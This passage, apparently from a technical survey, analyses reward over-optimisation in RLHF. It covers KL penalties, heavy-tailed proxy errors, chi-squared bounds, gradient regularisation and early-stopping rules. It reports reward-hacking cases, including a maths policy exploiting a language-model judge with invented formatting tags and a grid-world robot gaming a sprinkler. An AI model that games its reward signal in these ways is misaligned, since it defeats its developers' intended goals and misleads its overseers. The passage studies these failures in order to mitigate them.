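**Unused capacity** is the difference, in parameters or planning steps, between the largest policy or longest planning horizon the designer could have used and the one they chose. No formula converts these units into nats, because a small network can move a long way from its reference policy if training continues long enough. The commenter on Gillen's post called capacity an important implicit form of restraint. Gillen agreed but would not want to rely on it without a better formal understanding.

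| Kind of slack | Unit | Setting that gives 4 nats instead of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused KL budget | Nats | A limit of 4 nats |
| Unused training | Steps | 500 of 1,000 steps, with no KL penalty |
| Value slack | Standard deviations of proxy reward | 2.8, if the policy also stays as close to the reference as it can |
| Sampling slack | Fraction q | q = 1.8% |
| Unused capacity | Parameters or planning steps | None in general; measure the KL |

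The settings in the last column are equal only in KL. They can produce different policies, with different true rewards.

### Moving along the reward curve or raising it

Suppose gold reward follows the illustrative best-of-n curve from earlier, R = d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL. Gold reward is 0.8 at 16 nats and 1.2 at 4 nats, so slack that keeps the policy at 4 nats instead of 16 raises gold reward by half. Drawing fewer answers would give the same result, because the slack has only moved the policy back along the same curve. Gold reward on that curve cannot exceed its peak of 1.25, at 6.25 nats.

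The height of that peak depends on the proxy. Wang and colleagues write more generally that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward signal.

A method that raises the curve would be more valuable, because it would give a higher gold reward than the baseline at the same optimisation pressure.

| Result with slack | Baseline at the same KL | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 at 4 nats | 1.20 | The policy has moved back along the curve |
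| 1.10 at 4 nats | 1.20 | The method itself does harm |
| 1.10 at 16 nats | 0.80 | The curve falls more slowly, but a well-timed stop would still do better |
| 1.35 at 9 nats | 1.20 | The method beats every point on the baseline curve |

The result in the third row would still be useful. A team that can't locate the peak will often overshoot it, and a slower fall reduces the harm from doing so. Moving back along the curve also helps such a team, but all the kinds of slack that do this are interchangeable, so the team should choose whichever uses the fewest resources.

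Published experiments include both outcomes. When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of a KL penalty, gold reward depended only on how far the policy ended up from the reference, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find a change that raised the curve. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with a KL penalty, and periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current policy. In theory, these resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. If r is the proxy reward and λ is the penalty's weight, the ideal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), then rescales. After i rounds, the original probability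 has been multiplied by e^(ir/λ) before rescaling, the same as after a single round with weight λ/i.

In practice, no penalty weight matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the gold reward model rated 62.2% of summaries above the reference summaries with an ordinary penalty, and 78.1% with resets. Resets did clearly better for three of the four models tested, and the two methods were about level for the fourth (82.5% and 82.0%). Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because each round continues after the reward has levelled off, which gives the policy time to settle where the reward model is more accurate. If they are right, the benefit came from the route that training took rather than from keeping the policy close to its starting point, since resets allow it to move further away than a fixed penalty of the same weight does. Resets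 also require many more training steps.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* gives a similar reason why its method worked at distances from the reference policy where a KL penalty failed. It argues that a limit on KL excludes some answers that the reward model can score reliably and admits some that it can't.

### A protocol for the test

1. State the kind of slack, its unit and the run without slack that serves as the baseline.
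2. Fix the amount of slack, or the rule that will determine it, before looking at any gold reward on the test questions.
3. Tune the baseline as carefully as the method with slack, and trace its curve well past the peak.
4. Run both methods on the same proxies, with several random seeds.
5. Compare gold reward at equal KL, at equal proxy reward and at each method's peak.
6. Report the spread between seeds and the computing cost along with the averages.

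Step 5 compares the methods at equal KL, at equal proxy reward and by peak gold reward, because the three comparisons can give different results. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without raising the gold reward. Suppose the baseline's proxy reward is d, the penalised policy's is 1.1d, and both follow the illustrative gold curve. At equal KL, the penalty makes no difference to the gold reward. At an equal proxy reward of 4.4, the gold reward is 0.53 for the baseline and 0.80 for the penalised policy, so the penalty seems to help a lot. At an equal proxy reward of 2.2, the gold rewards are 1.23 and 1.20, so the penalty seems to do slight harm. Both methods peak at a gold reward of 1.25. The height of the peak doesn't depend on the horizontal scale, so it is the best single number for judging whether a method has raised the curve.

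*iADD* (2026) gives an example of comparing training methods for image generators at equal reward. It measures the diversity of each method's images at a fixed reward of 0.38, and their reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. Adding a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but it still did less well than the paper's own method, which used no penalty.

A single run that optimised the proxy too far is a weak baseline for a carefully chosen amount of slack. Carey compared sampling slack with an agent trained to maximise the proxy and an agent that imitated human demonstrations, on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. Sampling beat the maximiser on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than imitation on two of them. The experiment shows that the maximiser optimised too far. It did not include a maximiser that stopped early, so it cannot show whether sampling did anything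 more than limit optimisation.

A fairer design sweeps the settings of both methods and compares the resulting curves. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), also on image generation, adds a KL penalty to the rival methods and varies its strength for all of them. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each kind of restraint at each model size, and stopped runs early based on the runs' win rate in training.

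**Seeds.** Suppose gold reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the true gain from slack is 0.1. With three runs of each method, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.18, too wide to detect the gain. With seven runs of each, it is about ±0.09. Using the same proxies for both methods also helps, because differences between proxies cancel.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school-level maths problems, three times in each condition. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy averaged 20.7% without a KL penalty and 24.2% with one. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. When a simple program checked the answers and their format, accuracy fell from 52.1% without the penalty to 44.2% with it. The standard error there is only about 0.7 points, so the loss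 is clear. Critics of slack predict such a loss when the proxy is already accurate.

Each seed should repeat the whole process, including training the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues ran one experiment three times, with a new initial policy and reward model each time. Their preferred method, which penalises steep gradients, did much better than resets or a KL penalty when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better when it was strongest, and a single run could have favoured either method.

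To fix the amount of slack in advance, an experimenter can use the theory of Aouad and colleagues, which suggests a KL budget near log(pM) for M comparisons. This rule requires no gold reward, but it does require an estimate of p, the probability that an answer is relevant to a given question.

Gillen's approach is to measure the proxy's error on held-out data and use it to choose q. If the average error on reference answers is at most 0.02, choosing from the top fraction q can raise it to at most 0.02/q. A designer who can tolerate an average error of 0.5 would therefore set q to 4%. A commenter on the post warned that it will always be tempting to allow a little more optimisation, which is another reason to write q down beforehand.

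Other methods need true reward data first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for three ways of sampling answers, expected true reward has at most one peak as the sampling parameter changes. Its algorithm finds that peak using a one-time sample of true rewards. A fair test would use questions that were not used to set the parameter, and would choose the baseline's stopping point using the same sample of true rewards.

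### Ways the test goes wrong

The baseline may be past its peak. In the maths experiment with a language model as judge, the unrestrained policy's accuracy peaked early, and the policy then learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. A larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it, while the same model trained with a KL penalty reached 55.5%. The penalty prevented a collapse, but these figures don't show whether it raised the curve, because they don't compare it with the unrestrained run's best checkpoint.

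Sometimes the baseline already includes some slack. Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, and so also slows its departure from the original reference. Their runs with no KL penalty were therefore already somewhat restrained. This restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why. Adding slack to such a run tests only the effect of the extra slack.

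The opposite problem is slack that does not change the policy's behaviour. An agent allowed to give up a tenth of its proxy reward might give up nothing, and a KL limit of 20 nats does not restrain a policy that would have stopped at 16. Experimenters should report how much slack the policy used as well as how much they allowed. Otherwise a null result could mean either that slack does not reduce over-optimisation or that the policy did not use any.

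A sweep that ends before the gold reward peaks will make slack look purely harmful. On the illustrative curve, the gold reward is 1.15 at best-of-64 and still climbing, so any restraint below that point must lower the score. This result is correct for that range, but it doesn't show what slack would do beyond the peak.

Errors in measuring KL can also create a false difference. At 16 nats on the illustrative curve, underestimating a policy's KL by one nat makes it appear about 0.07 worse than it is relative to the curve. Near the peak, the same error has little effect because the curve is flat there. A method can also seem to raise the curve when it only reaches the same gold reward at a lower KL, by avoiding changes unrelated to reward. If such changes account for a fifth of the baseline's KL, a method that avoids them will have a gold reward of 1.24 at 4 nats, compared with the baseline's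 1.20, but its peak will still be 1.25, reached at 5 nats instead of 6.25.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results favours the method with more settings. An experimenter who compares ten amounts of slack with one baseline gives slack ten chances to score well by luck. Choosing the setting on one half of the questions and measuring performance on the other half, as when locating the peak, removes this advantage.

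Finally, averages can hide the effect that worries Carlsmith. Suppose five runs without slack all end with gold rewards between 1.15 and 1.25, and five runs with slack range from 0.6 to 1.8. Both sets could average 1.2, but a company that trains only one model would take a much bigger risk by using slack.

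## Penalising departure from a reference policy

When teams train language models by reinforcement learning, their usual form of slack is a KL penalty. They train the policy to maximise

(average proxy reward) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient λ is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Moving another nat away therefore improves the objective only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than λ. Some teams fix λ in advance, while others adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

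### What the coefficient does

KL is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the penalty works like a charge on each answer. An answer that becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy costs 2.3λ. Subtracting the charge gives an adjusted reward, r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)). At the optimum this must be equal for all answers, since otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability towards an answer with a higher adjusted reward. Setting it to a constant and solving for π gives

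π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

This is the exponentially tilted policy from earlier, with 1/λ as the inverse temperature.

Suppose proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Tilting raises their average by s²/λ and moves the policy s²/(2λ²) nats from the reference. With s = 1, the distance is 0.5 nats at λ = 1, 2 nats at λ = 0.5 and 8 nats at λ = 0.25. Halving λ or doubling s quadruples the distance.

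As 1/λ increases, weakening the penalty, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward among the tilted policy's current answers. Weakening the penalty therefore raises average true reward as long as the policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be better, and lowers it once they tend to be worse. A team could estimate the covariance by paying people to rate a sample of answers, but could not calculate it from proxy scores alone.

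### Does the penalty raise the curve?

When Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward. This widened the gap between the two, so they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

That result may depend on the training settings, as they warned, and a later experiment found evidence against it. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold reward. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. Adding a penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points at every size, whereas it should have added little if it were equivalent to early stopping.

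The training algorithm may explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues added a penalty to PPO, which already restrains the policy. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, which removes that built-in restraint, so their unpenalised runs were less constrained. Their tuning also favoured the penalty, because they tried several penalty weights at each size and kept the best. Stopping based on training data can also miss the peak. The evidence therefore suggests that a KL penalty mostly moves the policy along the curve, but may raise the curve when nothing else in the algorithm restrains the policy.

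Developers also disagree about whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it for tasks that a simple program can check, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability.

### When the error has a light tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses theory to describe more precisely when a KL penalty can work. It writes the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and its results depend on how often X is very large. X has a heavy tail if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one.

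Suppose first that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The tilting factor then splits in two:

e^((V + X)/λ) = e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy ends up with the same average true reward as if the designer had optimised the true reward itself with the same λ. The only harm from the error is some wasted KL. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference policy gains 2 in average true reward, compared with 2.83 for a perfect proxy at the same distance. Weakening the penalty always increases the average true reward, and the gain is unlimited if V has no upper limit.

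Kwa and colleagues count an exponential tail as light, but the theorem requires a lighter one. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and V is normal as before, the tilted policy exists only for λ above 1. As λ falls towards 1, the proxy reward grows without limit, while the true reward gains no more than 1.

### When the error has a heavy tail

With a heavy-tailed error, there are policies with enormous proxy reward at almost no KL. The construction has three steps:

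1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the reference policy's probability of an answer with a proxy reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of those answers from q to p, keeping their proportions to one another.
3. Scale down all other answers to make room.

The KL is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), and the first term accounts for nearly all the cost.

For example, suppose the proxy reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Answers above t then score 1.5t on average. Set p to 1/√t, and let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. By the earlier bound, a policy K nats from the reference policy can gain at most √(2K) in true reward.

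| Threshold t | q | p | KL in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Most that true reward can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 15,000 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. In further rows, the proxy reward would tend towards infinity and the KL towards zero. No penalty weight rules this out, because the KL term is already negligible.

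The trick works because the reward of an extreme answer grows in proportion to t, while log(1/q) grows only like log t. With a normal tail, log(1/q) grows like t²/2. Giving the extreme answers a probability of 1/t would add about t/2 nats to the KL divergence, which would increase as the answers became more extreme.

Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues note that they are only one family of high-scoring policies, and think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both KL and proxy reward grow, perhaps with true reward rising too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the most efficient way to make them more extreme while staying under the cap is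 to let the quality of ordinary answers fall back to the reference policy's level.

Designers could remove the heavy tail by clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range, but this is a poor fix when the real aim is also heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than to avoid a large one.

### Selecting the top scorers instead

The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that draws at random from all answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderately large error combined with a very good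 answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain a similar result by keeping the top fraction α of options ranked by the proxy. They spread goal values evenly between 0 and 1 and add independent errors to form the proxy. As α shrinks, the average goal value of the kept options rises and then stays flat if the errors are exponential, but if they follow a power law, it rises, falls sharply and returns to where it began.

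They also derive a rough lower limit for power-law errors of √(1/ρ² − 1) on α, the fraction of top-ranked options to choose from, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 allows choosing from about the top half, or only 0.7 nats of optimisation. A correlation of 0.99 allows choosing from the top 14%, or 2 nats. Choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed case. When the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, the decline started only at about one option in four million, a far smaller fraction than the formula's limit. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1.

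### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

To find out whether the danger is real, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

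Random samples reveal little about extremes, so they also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only 0.026 in average reward. On normally distributed scores, ordinary tilting at the same distance would gain about 5 standard deviations.

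The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the two models are small by current standards. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true reward. Still, these measurements don't support heavy tails as the explanation for over-optimisation in today's language models.

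### When the error depends on the true reward

Light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain why gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward is not enough to replace independence. In their counterexample, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling answers, because only they have errors. The average true reward of the selected answers levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the upper end of the middling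 range.)

Dependence between true reward and error can also make true reward fall, even when both have light tails. Suppose 99% of reference answers are ordinary, with true reward and error independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are broken, with a true reward of −2 and a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The KL-penalised optimum is then easy to calculate.

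| λ | KL in nats | Share of broken answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departure allowed | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 4.3% | 0.87 |
| 0.67 | 8.7 | 57% | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 99.6% | −1.98 |

The best coefficient is just below 1, and reducing it by a third from that value leaves the policy worse than the reference. Retraining the reward model so that its scores were 1.5 times as large would have the same effect. The penalty still works here, but only at a weight the designer cannot identify from the proxy.

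El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error depends on the goal. The error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. As selection tightens, the average goal value falls towards minus infinity.

### A chi-squared penalty with a guarantee

In the heavy-tail table, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0045 nats while chi-squared divergence rises from about 10⁴ to 10¹⁶. Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to bound the loss of true reward, and their only assumption about tails is that the variances are finite.

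Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Measure each reward's gain over the reference in units of its own standard deviation there. For any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures.

The bound follows from splitting the standardised proxy reward into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of a quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from true reward.

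The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A correlation ρ of 0.5 gives a λ of 0.87 standard deviations, and 0.9 gives 0.44. A weaker correlation increases the factor 1/ρ in the bound, but it also increases the penalty. For a policy with a proxy gain of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 if ρ is 0.9, but allows a loss of up to 0.13 if ρ is 0.5.

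The bound is demanding when applied to best-of-n. With normally distributed proxy rewards, best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations at a χ² of 1.29, so the bound guarantees an improvement if ρ exceeds 0.42. Best-of-64 raises it by 2.34 standard deviations at a χ² of 31, which requires ρ to exceed 0.91. Larger n may well be safe in practice even when ρ is too low for the theorem to establish it. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy improves on both rewards but the bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any policy.

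They tested the penalty in five environments. Three are the traffic, glucose and language-model tests described earlier. The fourth is a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. The fifth is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. Each figure below is the median true reward across five runs at the best coefficient.

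| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not attempted |

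In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty recovered about 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, while an ordinary KL penalty gave no improvement at any weight tried. In the pandemic simulator, the chi-squared penalty recovered about 11%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring occupancy. A KL penalty on occupancy did nearly as well as chi-squared for glucose (−48.9), and when the penalty counted only states and not actions, KL beat chi-squared in the pandemic environment (−10.24 against −10.68). What the penalty counts can matter a great deal. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the reference policy.

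In the language-model test, occupancy and action penalties are the same, so any benefit could come only from the switch to chi-squared. The scores of 16.94 and 16.81 differ by less than the spread between runs under the KL penalty, so the test doesn't show that the switch helps.

In tasks with many steps, the occupancy penalty achieved a higher best true reward than the KL penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an unpenalised run stopped when its true reward peaked, so it is unclear whether the penalty works better than stopping training at the right time. They also used the true reward to choose each method's coefficient, which a real designer could not do.

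### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The correlation bound treats the proxy as fixed and asks how badly the true reward could differ from it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn that worst case into the training objective. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of them is worst for it. With g as the proxy gain in standard deviations, the problem reduces to maximising

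ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

The new term is −g². Part of the policy's departure from the reference produced the proxy gain, and the known correlation determines how much that part contributes to the true gain. Only the remaining departure, χ² − g², can lower the true reward without lowering the proxy reward. For the policy with g = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed true gain at ρ = 0.9 rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

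Both bounds equal zero when g² = (1 − ρ²)χ² and are positive for exactly the same policies, so the sharper bound does not certify any additional policies as improvements. It does change the size of the guarantee, and hence which policy training favours.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. It achieved better worst-case reward than the original chi-squared method and competitive true reward. The worst-case gain is partly expected, because their method optimises worst-case reward directly. In a fairer test, they drew 1,000 random reward functions for each level of correlation, built from features such as speed and commuting time. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the robust policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

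Part of the improvement comes from measuring departure more accurately rather than from the new objective. The original implementation undertrained the discriminator that estimates occupancy. Training it for longer made the original method more robust too, and greatly reduced the time its policies spent in situations the reference policy never reached.

The designer must still choose ρ. Liu and colleagues searched in each environment for the value with the best worst-case return, which gave values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also developed a version for designers who know which features the true reward depends on but not their weights. It did better when those features were right and lost some of its advantage when the true reward included other features. They did not compare true reward at equal optimisation pressure for either version, so the results support robustness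 to an uncertain proxy but do not show a higher reward curve.

### Penalising steepness instead of distance

All the penalties so far discourage distance, even when the policy is moving somewhere the proxy scores correctly. Gradient regularisation allows the policy to go further but steers it away from places where the proxy reward changes abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

(average proxy reward) − γ × ‖gradient‖²,

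where the gradient measures how quickly the average proxy reward changes as the network's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their argument that this should make the proxy more accurate has three steps. A small gradient penalty favours flat maxima, where a slight change to the parameters barely changes the reward. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. If similar answers have similar true rewards, every such pair involves a scoring error, so fewer pairs means fewer such errors.

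Suppose similar answers differ by at most 0.1 in true reward, and 10% of the policy's answer pairs are similar but differ by more than 2 in proxy reward. The formula for the last step then implies that the reward model's average prediction loss on the policy's answers is at least 0.025 higher than a perfect model's.

The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe text, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. In a summarisation run with periodic resets of the KL reference, the gradient jumped after each reset and then declined, and the reward model's loss declined with it. In another run, a strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers below its starting level, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did.

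The method adds little to training time. After computing the gradient, the trainer moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's effect. In one set of maths experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The table gives win rates against reference answers on the instruction task and accuracy on school-level maths problems. A language model or a simple program checked the maths answers during training.

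| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, program as judge, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
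| Maths, program as judge, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The instruction results are the best evidence that gradient regularisation raises the curve. All the runs stopped early and used each penalty at its best strength, so the comparison is roughly between the curves' peaks. The gradient penalty was tried at no more strengths than the KL penalty, so extra tuning does not explain the result. However, no plot compares the two at equal KL, and the 1.6-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters is small.

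The gradient penalty improved results when a program was the judge, a setting where a KL penalty did not help. The reward in those runs combined correctness with several points for formatting, and the unpenalised policy optimised mainly for formatting. In a separate test on harder maths problems, the unpenalised policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

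Ackermann and colleagues also tried to reproduce the benefit of resets with an ordinary KL penalty that weakened on a schedule. This penalty did better than a fixed one but not as well as resets.

A penalty on steepness cannot help where the proxy is flat and wrong, and they acknowledge that it could even steer training towards such places. For example, a reward model that added a small, steady bonus for every extra word would give similar scores to similar answers, so it would not look steep, and the policy could keep padding its answers.

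## Stopping optimisation early

A team can also keep the training objective unchanged and stop training while the proxy reward is still rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward can start to fall partway through training, and derives a rule for stopping before it does.

### Why true reward turns down

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which total reward rises fastest.

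Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a study. Let x be the share of kitchen visits on which it washes the dishes, and y the share of study visits on which it clears the desk. Every policy is a point (x, y) in the unit square. The proxy is 2x + y, but the owner's true reward is 2x − y, because they can't find their papers on a cleared desk. The robot acts at random when training starts.

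| Point (x, y) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the square (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Corner (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The proxy rises fastest if x, how often the robot washes the dishes, grows twice as fast as y, how often it clears the desk. True reward rises too at first, because the clean dishes outweigh the lost papers. At x = 1 the robot washes the dishes on every visit, so it can raise the proxy further only by clearing the desk more often. The path then follows the edge x = 1, and true reward falls. The proxy's error about the desk is the same throughout, but true reward starts to fall only when the robot has no way left to raise both rewards.

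A larger problem has many more faces, and the path may turn many times. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely if the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions. Real training algorithms follow this steepest path only approximately.

### The stopping rule

The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It stops training before the first step for which

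(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (fastest possible rate of gain),

where distance is the straight-line distance between the two policies' visit frequencies. In the example, the angle is 53°, and its sine is 0.8. The proxy rises at its fastest possible rate until the path reaches the edge, then at 45% of that rate. Since 45% is below 80%, the rule stops the robot at the edge, where true reward peaks.

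The guarantee comes from adding angles. A step raises a reward if it points less than 90° away from the reward's direction. If the step is φ from the proxy and the true reward is at most θ from the proxy, the step and the true reward are at most φ + θ apart. While that sum is no more than 90°, the step cannot lower true reward. Beyond 90°, it would lower at least one of the true rewards that the designer considers possible. Along the edge of the square, φ is 63° and the sum is 116°, so a step there could lower true reward.

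On the steepest path, the rate of gain never increases. If a later stretch were steeper, a straight line cutting the corner would have been steeper from the start, and the polytope contains that line because it has no dents. The first point at which the rule applies is therefore the best place on the path to stop if the designer wants to protect against the worst possible true reward. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

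The chi-squared bound from the previous section has the same form, because √(1 − ρ²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is the correlation ρ. That bound compares a policy with the reference policy, whereas the stopping rule checks each step. The stopping rule therefore also prevents a fall from the peak that would still leave the policy better than the reference.

To use the rule, a designer needs the visit frequencies and a reliable θ. Running the policy gives noisy estimates of the frequencies. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy. Overestimating θ only stops training too soon, but underestimating it can remove the protection entirely. In the example, a limit of 20° would let the robot continue to the corner.

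Even a correct limit can make a designer stop too early. Another owner, who values clean dishes and clear desks equally, has a true reward of x + y, only 18° from the proxy. Full optimisation would raise it from 1 to 2. A designer who knows only the 53° limit would stop at 1.75 and lose a quarter of the possible gain.

### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and sets of states with random transitions. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

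They varied optimisation pressure in two ways. Maximal causal entropy adds a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by α, and finds the best policy for the combined reward. Boltzmann rationality calculates the value Q of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards, and chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). They report pressure as e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1.

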